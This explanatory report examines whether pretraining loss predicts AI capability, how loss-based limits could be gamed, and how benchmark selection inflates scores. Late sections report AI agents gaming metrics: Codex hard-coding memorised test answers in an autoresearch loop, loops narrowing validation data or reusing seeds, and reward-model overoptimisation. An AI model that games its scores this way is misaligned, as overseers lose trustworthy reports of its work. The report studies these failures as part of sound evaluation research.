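Progress in loss and progress on capability indices have also sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at that time. Anthropic's progress on the index sped up similarly in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that reinforcement learning had the same effect there, but later.

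When OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in early 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's own index showed a corresponding change. Techkoll reports that METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest a reason in a note published on 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many tokens to reach an answer. Progress at using tokens can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat. The balance between these two abilities has varied across OpenAI's models over time, so the index may have kept rising steadily even as the source of its gains changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note has had less review than its reports. If the hypothesis is right, forecasting a finished model's abilities requires at least the base model's loss and some measure of how much the model gains from reasoning.

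### Comparing one company with another

Pachocki wants developers to compare their losses, but each company measures loss on its own code. Code with a lot of boilerplate is easier to predict than code full of unusual calculations, so a lower loss might only mean that a company tested on easier code. Converting the losses to bits per byte would correct for differences in tokenization but not for differences in the code.

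Kaplan therefore thinks only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been flatter until then, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

Even comparing how fast two companies' losses fall can be misleading. Suppose two equally good models both improve by 0.10 nats per token on difficult code. If one company tests only on difficult code, its loss falls by 0.10. If the other company's test is half difficult code and half tokens that its model already predicts almost perfectly, its loss falls by only 0.05, and it would seem to be progressing half as fast.

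Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, so a falling loss on code may exaggerate their general progress. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 30 November 2026) provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The losses on the three were strongly correlated, and the choice of collection made little difference to the main result. OpenAI's models may differ, since their training data are private.

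Ivanov's method also shows how to make a fairer comparison. It used only text newer than the models' training data and measured loss in a way that did not depend on how each model split text into tokens. Outsiders can't run this test on a closed model by themselves, but an evaluator working inside each company could run it on the same new text. Without a common test, OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses are useful for tracking each company's own progress but not for determining which company is ahead.

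### Setting a limit on loss

Researchers keep finding ways to train better models, with lower loss, using the same amount of computing power, so a limit on loss would cover improvements that a limit on computing power would miss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus therefore considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute alone, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's analysis, calls it "a natural metric to track and create limits around". TheZvi quotes both responses to Pachocki's post.

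But Kaplan's figures are a more serious problem for a limit on pretraining loss than for a forecast based on it. An agreement among developers not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 has the higher capability score.

Kaplan also warns that developers would respond to such a rule by doing more reinforcement learning, and that this "may be a more dangerous path". During reinforcement learning, a model can learn to exploit flaws in how its answers are scored. The rule could therefore slow one kind of progress while making the resulting models harder to trust.

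Ivanov's study roughly estimates how much progress a limit would not affect. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. The coefficient on the date estimates how much ECI improves each year when loss stays the same.

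| Trend | ECI points per year | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the same loss | 6.9 | 4.8–9.0 (95%) |
| Best open-weight models | 13.3 | 11.6–14.9 (90%) |

The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that if the result also applies to the leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Over two years, models at the limit would gain about 14 points instead of 27.

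That conclusion depends on developers dividing their effort as they did in the past. Under a limit, they would probably move researchers and computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which might speed up progress at fixed loss. Progress might instead slow down if reinforcement learning works less well without better base models to start from. The data don't show which would happen, because no developer in the study was working under a limit. The sample is also small, and using only one company's models could change the estimate considerably, though 52% stayed within the margin of error in every check. Ivanov doesn't claim that the estimate makes a limit a bad idea, since halving the speed may be worthwhile.

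Developers could also get around the limit by making a model's loss look worse. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. A subtler trick would be to give 3% of the probability at every step to tokens that never occur in the test. This adds about 0.03 to the loss, enough to turn 0.68 into 0.71, without changing how the model ranks the other tokens. Developers competing for the lowest loss at least have to build models that predict the test text well, but a limit rewards a higher loss, which is much easier to produce. Inspectors with access to the model could catch crude tricks, and Kaplan suggests that scrutiny from regulators might discourage them.

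Someone would also have to decide where to set the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's expected range of 0.68 to 0.70 is based on one company's past models and its own code, so another company couldn't simply adopt the same numbers.

Kaplan proposes combining several measures and having outside evaluators check them. According to oaoage, these would cover overall capability, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. They are closer to Kaplan's stated concern that AI might improve itself without human oversight. Anthropic had already begun publishing related figures in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the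 company's AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

Loss could still serve as an early warning alongside these measures, because developers can calculate it before reinforcement learning begins. If a base model's loss is unexpectedly low, they could test the model for dangerous abilities before training it further.

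## How often loss ranks models correctly

OpenAI and Anthropic each based their arguments about loss on only a few models, too few to show how often loss ranks models correctly. Several research groups have ranked larger sets of models by loss and by task results, then compared the two rankings. The rankings mostly agree when the models are versions of one training recipe, and agree less when the models differ in training data or come from different developers. The choice of validation text can affect the agreement just as much.

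### Rank correlation and pairwise agreement

Suppose a developer has four models.

| Model | Loss | Task score | Rank by loss | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.10 | 58% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2.15 | 61% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2.30 | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2.40 | 45% | 4 | 4 |

Four models make six pairs. Loss and task score rank five of them in the same order and differ only on A and B, so their pairwise agreement is 83%. Random guessing would average 50%. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs on which the two measures agree minus the share on which they disagree, here 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. Without ties, pairwise agreement equals (1 + tau)/2.

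Spearman's correlation uses d, the difference between a model's two ranks. For n models it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

In the example, d² is 1 for A and B and 0 for the others, which gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. When researchers correlate scores with the loss itself, a good result is close to −1.

Spearman correlation and pairwise agreement are easy to confuse. If loss and score have a joint normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.36 (ignoring the sign) means they agree on which model is better in about 62% of pairs. A correlation of 0.81 means about 81%, and 0.88 means about 85%.

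A high correlation doesn't guarantee that loss picks the best model. In the table, loss picks A although B is better. If C and D had swapped places instead, all three figures would be the same, but loss would have picked the best model.

### Versions of one recipe

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that loss was a good guide for choosing a learning rate and batch size. The experiment used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks from four business customers. Some runs adjusted every parameter, and others used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. An AI judge graded each model's answers to 200 held-out examples.

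Within each combination of model and training method, lower loss went with better answers. The Spearman correlation was strongest for Qwen with LoRA, at −0.88, and weakest for Qwen with full fine-tuning, at −0.38. The weakest correlation was partly due to two tasks on which eight runs had very similar losses and the correlation was close to zero.

The training data probably helped loss rank the models correctly. A model had redrafted each training answer until it passed the task's own evaluation, which the judge later used for grading. A model with low loss therefore gave high probability to answers the judge would accept. With ordinary training data, where some answers are poor, the correlation could well be weaker.

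The earlier finding that flatness adds little to loss for this choice comes from the same runs. The flatness measure was how steeply the log probability of a sampled token changed with the parameters, so a lower number meant a flatter minimum. Across nine models that had not yet had this fine-tuning, flatness had a much stronger correlation than loss (−0.90 against −0.35). But larger models were also flatter, and adjusting for size weakened the flatness correlation to about −0.15. Among the fine-tuned models, flatness was a weaker guide than loss in all four groups, and in one its correlation had the wrong sign.

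Flatness may still help break ties. When two runs had losses within 0.01 nats, the flatter one scored higher in 57% to 77% of pairs, depending on the group. The 77% figure comes from only 22 pairs, so it is weak evidence for measuring flatness routinely.

Loss was less reliable in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026). Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model for many epochs on the same 75 million tokens and tried three ways to stop it memorising them. One replaced some input tokens with random ones, another reversed half the texts, and the third sometimes trained the model to predict a token up to five places ahead. The table gives the validation loss and the average accuracy on five benchmarks.

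| Changes to training | Validation loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three, with fewer random tokens | 3.792 | 42.9% |
| Reversed texts and later tokens | 3.824 | 42.1% |
| Random tokens | 3.826 | 42.5% |
| Later tokens | 3.870 | 43.3% |
| Random tokens and reversed texts | 3.884 | 41.2% |
| Random tokens and later tokens | 3.909 | 41.2% |
| Reversed texts | 3.910 | 42.5% |
| None | 4.000 | 41.0% |

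With unrounded averages, loss and accuracy rank 21 of the 28 pairs of models (75%) in the same order, and the Spearman correlation between them is −0.64. The model with the lowest loss came second in accuracy, 0.4 percentage points behind the top model. Chen and colleagues attribute the mismatch to noisy benchmarks, which is plausible because leaving out one benchmark, COPA, reduces the agreement to 19 pairs and changes which model is most accurate.

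Loss and task results are most closely related in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, where models with 14 to 600 million parameters trained on text from one corpus. Some runs repeated the text, and others added paraphrases of it. Average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve when plotted against loss, and so did average bits per byte on the correct answers to harder tasks, such as school mathematics and programming.

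The paper concludes that validation loss is enough to predict a model's abilities, whatever the training setting, but this is broader than the evidence supports. The largest model was over 40 times the size of the smallest, so a close overall fit is little evidence that loss correctly ranks models with nearly equal losses. Averaging over benchmarks also smooths out differences between tasks. All the runs used the same architecture and source of text, so the result provides little evidence about comparisons between models that differ in either.

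Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) found in *Mix, Don't Tune* that loss was very good at choosing a checkpoint within a run. They trained models with up to 1.43 billion parameters on a small Arabic dataset, often mixed with English, and tested them on school science questions. In about 700 bilingual runs, the checkpoint with the lowest Arabic loss was typically only 0.21 percentage points less accurate in Arabic than the best checkpoint of the same run. The reported correlation of 0.97 is between those two accuracies across runs, not between loss and accuracy, so the small gap is the clearer evidence.

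### Models trained on different data

The same experiments show how loss can fail when the training data change. For the largest model, with the same training settings, adding English to the 200 million tokens of Arabic reduced Arabic loss as much as expanding the Arabic text to 3.2 times its size would have. But it raised accuracy on the Arabic questions as much as expanding the Arabic text to 8.1 times its size would have.

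By these estimates, a model trained only on Arabic, using a collection of a billion tokens (five times the original amount), would have a lower loss than that bilingual model but answer fewer questions correctly. Jeha and colleagues suggest that the English text supplied facts missing from the Arabic. Predicting more Arabic text of the same kind requires few of those facts, so learning them does little to lower Arabic loss.

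The figure of 8.1 is uncertain because it depends on one machine-translated benchmark. The largest Arabic-only model trained on the original collection with those settings scored 31.1%, where guessing would give 25%. Loss did correctly rank the bilingual model higher when both models' Arabic data was limited to the original 200 million tokens.

In a larger comparison, *DataDecide* trained models on 25 text collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to a billion parameters. The 150-million-parameter models ranked in the same order as the billion-parameter models for about 80% of the pairs of collections, or about 240 of 300.

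Both the small and large models' rankings came from accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, so this result is a useful yardstick but not a success rate for validation loss. It shows that a small experiment can put about one pair in five in the wrong order even when it measures the right tasks. Some disagreement is unavoidable because a billion-parameter model's accuracy can vary with the random seed used in training, with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks for some collections.

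*DataDecide* tested eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, which could help because one collection can overtake another as models grow. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking models of one size. The benchmark mattered more than the method. Very small models could rank collections for ARC Easy, a set of science questions, but for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rankings were little better than chance until the models reached the target size.

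*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that extrapolation often fails for individual tasks too. Of the 46 tasks it re-examined from an earlier study, only 18 (39%) showed a smooth, predictable relationship between loss and performance. On other tasks, performance fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

The 39% figure doesn't measure how often loss ranks models correctly. If performance jumps suddenly at a certain loss, a developer can't forecast the jump from small models, but the model with the lower loss may still be better. A trend can also fail to appear because the candidates' losses are too similar. BoolQ scores showed no trend across 200 *DataDecide* checkpoints, but did show one in another set of models with a wider range of losses.

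In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) built two artificial datasets to make loss and task performance disagree. Each sequence had a long background pattern followed by a short puzzle, in which the model had to tell whether two symbols belonged to the same group. Dataset A had more regular backgrounds than dataset B, but only 10% of its puzzles followed the rule, compared with 95% in B. Li trained a small transformer on each dataset, then trained a classifier on each transformer's internal representations and tested the classifier on puzzles with altered backgrounds.

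| Random seed | How much lower A's loss was (nats) | How much more accurate B was (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.24 | −0.6 |
| 123 | 1.24 | 24.9 |
| 456 | 1.22 | 47.4 |

A had the lower loss every time, but B led to better accuracy with two of the three seeds. When Li made the puzzles equally reliable in both datasets, A's loss was still about 1.27 nats lower, but the average difference in accuracy nearly disappeared. The regular backgrounds were therefore enough to lower A's loss without making its model better at the puzzle.

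Li attributes B's advantage to its more useful puzzles, but in a test with identical backgrounds and the original difference in puzzles, B led by an average of only 1.6 percentage points. The large gaps seem to appear only when both the backgrounds and the puzzles differ, perhaps because a model trained on A mostly learns the background and learns little from the rare puzzles that follow the rule.

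The experiment also measured each model's loss on its own dataset. A's sequences were easier to predict, so the two losses weren't strictly comparable.

### Models from different families

The fine-tuning researchers saw a similar problem when they compared models from two developers. Among the nine models they had not fine-tuned, lower loss went with better answers on every task within both the Qwen and Llama families. When they combined the families, the correlation between loss and answer quality was only −0.35. On some tasks, Llama models predicted the reference answers better than Qwen models of similar size, but the judge gave the Llama models' own answers lower grades.

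Patel and colleagues tested a more varied group of 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They compared loss on general web text with scores on six difficult benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The average rank correlation was 0.36 (with signs reversed so that higher is better), ranging from 0.25 to 0.54 across the benchmarks. Differences in post-training may partly explain the low correlation, since Zhang and colleagues had already found perplexity a weaker guide for instruction-tuned models than for base models.

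To improve on loss, Patel and colleagues ran each candidate on a worked solution to every benchmark problem, written by three strong AI models, rather than having it solve the problems itself. At each token, they recorded the probabilities the candidate gave to possible next tokens. They used the last 1,000 tokens of each solution and kept solutions that reached a wrong answer.

They calculated ten statistics from these probabilities. One is log loss, and others include whether the solution's next token was among the candidate's top five guesses and how spread out its probabilities were. They averaged each statistic over the tokens in eight ways, for instance giving more weight to rare tokens or to those where the candidate was unsure. With m for the statistic at a token and w for its weight, the average is

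(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_T m_T) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_T)

Suppose a candidate model's top prediction matches the solution on two easy tokens but not on a third, difficult one. A plain average gives it a score of 67%. Weighting the tokens 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, because the model's prediction was much less certain on the third, lowers the score to 20%. This weighting can separate two models that both predict routine words well but differ at the important steps.

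Applying eight kinds of weighting to each of ten statistics gives 80 measures. Using pairs of models with known benchmark scores, a program adjusted how these measures were combined until the better model in each pair tended to get the higher combined score.

| Measure | Average rank correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| One chosen measure | 0.54 |
| Combination of three measures | 0.78 |
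| Combination of all 80 measures | 0.81 |

The improvement is large, but the comparison favours the learned combinations. For each test, Patel and colleagues fitted them using four benchmarks and 60% of the models, then ranked all 18 models on the other two benchmarks. The tasks were new, but the fitting had already used scores from most of the models on similar tasks. A developer with those scores could rank the models by their average score, which the main comparison doesn't include. The method would be most useful for a new model with no scores, so a separate result for the models left out of the fitting would be more informative.

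No single measure works everywhere, either. The best one for choosing between model families wasn't the best for choosing training data, so a developer needs some benchmark scores to find a suitable combination. Patel and colleagues list several cases they haven't tested, including mixture-of-experts models, long documents, open-ended writing and agents that carry out tasks. They also don't know how much worse the method would perform if the worked solutions were of lower quality.

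The test on *DataDecide*'s 25 collections used solutions written by a Llama model. One measure, based on how often the right token was among the top five guesses, ranked over 85% of pairs correctly while using about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train the target model. Ranking by benchmark accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do as well. However, the researchers chose this measure after trying all 80 measures on the same collections, so it could be less accurate on new ones.

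### The choice of validation text

Changing the validation text can change which training data seem better, even with the same candidates and the same task. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a mixture that also includes code. The two groups had similar HellaSwag scores at the same loss on C4 text, but the C4 models scored much higher than the RedPajama models at the same loss on code in 100 programming languages.

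The likely reason is that RedPajama's code helped its models predict the validation code without helping much with HellaSwag. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama looked better than those trained on C4 when compared at the same loss on C4 text, but worse when compared at the same loss on code.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes trouble that the Russian company Yandex had with validation text while developing a mixture-of-experts model. Its developers trained small models with different learning rates and batch sizes, and used their losses to predict the best settings for larger ones. Loss should work fairly well for this kind of choice within one recipe. To check the prediction, they trained one model with the recommended batch size and another with half of it, adjusting the learning rate to suit. The model trained with the smaller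 batch did significantly better on ten benchmarks and worse on one, with no clear difference on 48.

They then checked how well several validation texts ranked models, compared with average benchmark scores.

| Validation text | Agreement with benchmark ranking |
|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | 42% |
| Selected web documents | 87% |
| Selected benchmark data | 93% |
| Selected code | 94% |

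If these figures are shares of pairs, the usual choice of held-out training documents did slightly worse than guessing. The choice of validation text also changed the recommended learning rate, which was 0.00051 with the original text and averaged 0.00082 with the best alternatives.

The high figures for the selected texts need a fresh test, because the developers chose the code for how well losses on it agreed with programming benchmarks, and some of that agreement could be luck. Suppose a developer has five models and tries validation texts that rank them at random. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders match the benchmarks on at least nine of the ten pairs of models, so each text has about a 4% chance of doing that well. If the developer tries 20 unrelated texts, the chance that at least one does that well is 57%.

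A proper test would use models that played no part in choosing the texts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* doesn't report one, but it does compare the new training settings with the developers' baseline settings. With the new settings, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens improved on 8 of 13 benchmark measures and its overall average rose from 68.6% to 69.1%, though its programming average fell from 82.0% to 80.7%. This shows a small overall benefit from the new settings, but not that the selected texts would rank another set of models correctly.

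## How task diagnostics mislead in their turn

The validation texts that Yandex selected may have agreed with its benchmarks partly by luck, because the developers tried several and kept the best. Task diagnostics carry the same risk, because developers use results from a limited number of test questions to pick one winner from many candidates.

### The best of ten equal models

If a model can answer a fraction p of all possible questions correctly, its score on n randomly chosen questions has a standard error of

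√(p(1 − p)/n)

On a test of 500 questions, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If ten models all have this accuracy, the highest of their scores will, by chance, be on average 1.54 standard errors too high, at about 53.4%. A developer who picks that model gets one that is no better than the others, with a score that overstates its accuracy by an average of 3.4 points. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

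| Equally good models | Expected overstatement, 500 questions (points) | Expected overstatement, 5,000 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.8 |

The table assumes that the models' errors are independent, but models usually get many of the same questions right. If each pair of models disagrees on 20% of the questions, instead of the 50% that independence implies, the overstatement for ten models and 500 questions falls from 3.4 points to 2.2.

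When the candidates really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard formula for that part. If the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of s, the measurement errors have a standard deviation of e, and both follow a normal distribution, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

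s² / (s² + e²)

If s is 1 point and e is 2.2, only a sixth of the apparent lead is real. The best of ten would appear to be 3.8 points above average but would actually be 0.6 above. With 5,000 questions, it would appear to be 1.9 points above and would actually be 1.3 above.

A smooth loss can provide more information than accuracy from the same questions, because accuracy changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong. Suppose a new version of a model raises the probability of the right answer on 300 of 500 questions and lowers it on the other 200, but only 20 answers flip, 12 to right and 8 to wrong. If each question were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as favourable as 300 to 200 would occur less than once in 100,000 tries. Accuracy rises by 0.8 points, but with 20 flips, chance alone would produce a gain at least that large 25% of the time. Log loss is also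 noisy, though, because a few confident mistakes can dominate it.

### Picking a checkpoint

A model's answers also change from one checkpoint to the next. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Scores improved over the long run but kept rising and falling between checkpoints in eight of the nine types of task, and larger models weren't consistently steadier. On many individual questions, the largest model repeatedly switched between right and wrong answers. Over the last fifth of its training, its multiple-choice score had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, while its average over all tasks had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

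Averaging the parameters of neighbouring checkpoints reduced these swings. When checkpoints are close together, the averaged model's score should be roughly the average of their scores, so the ups and downs partly cancel. In one of Nishida and colleagues' settings, the overall score's standard deviation fell from 0.006 to 0.004, while the score itself rose from 0.477 to 0.483. The cancellation would explain the steadier score but not the higher one. Averaging also doesn't require the developer to identify the best checkpoint.

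Small validation sets may explain why Apicella and colleagues changed their advice about choosing checkpoints by accuracy. The first version of *Don't stop me now*, from February 2026, advised against doing so. They counted how often the chosen checkpoint was statistically indistinguishable from the best one in the run. With early stopping and a patience of 10 epochs, this happened in 6.0% of cases when choosing by cross-entropy and 0.4% when choosing by accuracy. Without early stopping, the figures were 5.6% and 2.6%.

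The revised version measured the size of the shortfall and dropped tabular datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples. Choosing by accuracy from a full run now did better than choosing by cross-entropy, with a 95th-percentile shortfall on tabular data of 10.4% rather than 12.5%. Some datasets in the first version had fewer than 20 validation examples, so many checkpoints could tie on accuracy. The change of measure may also have affected the result. Both versions compare the chosen checkpoint with the one that scored best on the test set. That best score is partly luck (the winner's curse), so the reported shortfalls are probably too large.

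Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect in 75 fine-tuning runs, where the median gap between the best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points. They split the test questions in half, picked each run's most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to pick it but only 0.05 points better on the other, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck.

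They also compared rules that choose a checkpoint using separate validation questions. One rule, which needs no answer key, picks the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the run's checkpoints. The table shows the gain in accuracy over keeping the last checkpoint, with 95% intervals.

| Rule | 60 mathematics runs | 12 commonsense runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |
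| Highest validation accuracy | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Most agreement with other checkpoints | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |

Choosing a checkpoint by loss did worse than keeping the last one, while choosing by accuracy avoided that harm but brought no clear benefit. Increasing the number of validation questions from 32 to about 300 raised the accuracy rule's result on mathematics by 0.32 points. In a further test with 1,024 mathematics questions, however, choosing by loss was only 0.10 points behind keeping the last checkpoint, and the interval was wide. The runs were also short, at 249 to 756 training steps. Keeping the last checkpoint could be a much worse rule in a longer run that eventually damages the model.

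Loss can be very noisy too. *TrialJev* (Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains, 2026) trained models to judge whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial and chose checkpoints by loss on 2,233 patient–trial pairs. In one run, this loss moved between 0.54 and 1.04 from checkpoint to checkpoint. The pairs came from only 15 patients. On the test set, accuracy varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 10 to 12 points. If the 15 patients varied as much, their average accuracy would have a standard error of nearly 3 points, compared with less than 1 if all 2,233 pairs were independent.

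A noisy choice of checkpoint doesn't always change test accuracy much. In two runs where loss had picked a very early checkpoint, Ibrahim and colleagues also tested a later one. Test accuracy differed by 0.3 points in one run and 0.1 in the other. The choice may have mattered more for their smallest models without prior clinical training. For these, loss picked checkpoints with test accuracies of 53% to 55%, which is close to guessing. Accuracy on the 15 patients later reached 65% to 67% in some of those runs, but the researchers didn't run the later checkpoints on the test set, so we can't tell whether the improvement was real.

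### Signals that correlate but do not select

More test questions don't help if a diagnostic measures the wrong thing, as SCR and TPP seem to do for sparse autoencoders. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) studies a less obvious case, that of choosing models for biological data unlike their training data, where validation loss can fail. In one task, every protein variant in the test set was fitter than any in the training set.

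Researchers trained 48 small networks at a time and calculated a signal from each network's average squared activations on its training data. On most tasks, networks with a lower signal tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, which is the loss on new data minus the loss on training data. But a developer wants the lowest loss on new data, which also depends on the training loss. Suppose network A has a training loss of 0.20 and a gap of 0.30, while network B has a training loss of 0.50 and a gap of 0.10. A developer using a signal that measured the gap perfectly would choose B, although A has the lower loss on new data, 0.50 against 0.60.

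Nagarsekar and colleagues also added each network's rank on the signal to its rank on validation loss and chose the network with the lowest total. This reduced error on new data in three of the four main comparisons but increased it in the fourth, the protein task described above. Developers most needed a better method on that task, because validation loss was least reliable there. Using the signal to guide a search for better training settings mostly made little difference.

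One of the signal's successes was misleading. On a task about variants of the enzyme amylase, choosing by the signal alone beat choosing by validation loss in all 20 repetitions. But in the typical network it picked, 99.8% of the units were inactive, and the network predicted almost the same value for every variant, close to the training average. That happened to give a low squared error on the new data, but such a network is useless for finding the best variants. When the researchers removed networks like this, only one of the three improvements from combining the signal with validation loss remained statistically significant, and the harm on the fourth task persisted.

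### Metrics under selection pressure

Repeated selection on a flawed metric makes the metric a less reliable guide, because selection favours candidates that benefit from its errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the point at which raising a proxy reward lowers the true reward.

In the best-known experiments, from 2022, Gao and colleagues trained language models to score well on reward models, networks that estimate how good an answer is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that they compared the score from the reward model used in training with that from a separate reference model. The gap between the two scores grew with more optimisation, and eventually the answers got worse even as their training score rose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that retraining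 the reward model on new human feedback slows this process, but helps less each time.

The effect varied smoothly with the size of the reward model and depended only weakly on the size of the model being trained, though *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the experiments trained models of just two sizes. Later experiments found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a reward model. In those experiments, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion.

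Automated research loops can also inflate an ordinary test score by repeatedly selecting for it. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions for a task. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. The final score on that set was higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions, by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

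A loop can therefore show progress when there is none. When a newer model started from instructions that already worked well, loops with 16 questions showed average gains of 12.5 points at classifying questions and 14.1 at classifying bank customers' requests. On held-out questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and didn't change on the second.

Stricter rules for accepting changes did not fix this. Requiring a statistically significant improvement reduced the real gains on question classification by 7.4 points for one model and 12.3 for another, apparently because it rejected too many useful changes. Scoring the first and final instructions on 64 questions the loop had never used was a better check. This removed the average bias, though a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

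Luck alone can produce this inflation, but some agents also exploit the metric. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write a program that identifies which Quran verses appear in a speech transcript. The agents worked alone and kept changes that lowered an error score. Over three runs each, Claude Code's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's averaged 0.007. But each of Codex's programs contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. Many of these numbers were memorised answers to particular test recordings, and one program had an entry that matched a single garbled transcript to its verse.

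The loop had made hard-coding easy because it scored the agents on the same recordings they were using for development, and its error reports listed the correct verses. The researchers then held out some recordings, hid the correct answers, told the agents about the held-out set and isolated the runs from one another. The hard-coded answers disappeared, but because the researchers made all four changes together, we can't tell which one mattered most. Three runs on one task also don't establish a general difference between the agents.

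Other loops have had similar problems. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) mentions loops that improved their score by changing random seeds or narrowing the validation data. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026), a loop edited the prompt that a language model used to classify quotations. Experts found two faults that had raised its main score, including cues in the prompt that anticipated the answer. A loop that keeps whatever raises the score is unlikely to catch such faults by itself.

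### Choosing the diagnostic after seeing the results

Developers can also fool themselves without changing any model, by choosing which diagnostic counts after seeing the results. Suppose a developer compares two equally good models on ten independent diagnostics, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference that looks significant. The chance that at least one shows such a difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the developer reports only a diagnostic that shows a difference, readers can't tell how many others did not.

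The second Quran experiment shows how much such a decision can matter. Its score summed errors in identifying the verses, splitting the transcript between them, and rejecting recordings that weren't recitation. On held-out recordings, Claude Code had the lower average score, 0.121 to Codex's 0.251. Without the rejection part, Codex had the lower average, 0.085 to 0.121. The reversal came entirely from one mistake in one Codex run, which added 0.5 to that run's score because only two held-out recordings weren't recitation.

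Setting aside a measure based on two recordings is reasonable, and Askarbekuly and colleagues report the results both ways. But they did not mention the narrower score in any of the three hypotheses they fixed beforehand. Someone who needs the program to reject other kinds of speech would have to test it on many more recordings of such speech before choosing either agent's version.

Fixing hypotheses in advance makes it harder to keep an explanation that later fails. In an exploratory study with three random seeds, Hu and Tang saw loops make models worse at classifying bank customers' requests. They recorded the prediction that this would happen again, then tested it with eight new seeds. The average drop was 0.6 points, well within the noise, and four of the eight runs got worse.

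A rule fixed in advance protects against this only if the developer follows it. Gadd, for example, overrode the rule for choosing a Symphonym model because model A did better on other tests. That may have been reasonable, but it meant that a lucky result on any of those tests could have influenced the choice.

Even if nobody fixed the procedure in advance, a developer can estimate how much the search contributed to the best score. *EvoQuantLab* (2026), a system for automated quantitative research, runs equally long searches on shuffled data and compares the best real score with the best score from each shuffled search. If the developer chose the diagnostic afterwards, each shuffled search would also have to try every diagnostic the developer considered and keep the most favorable result.

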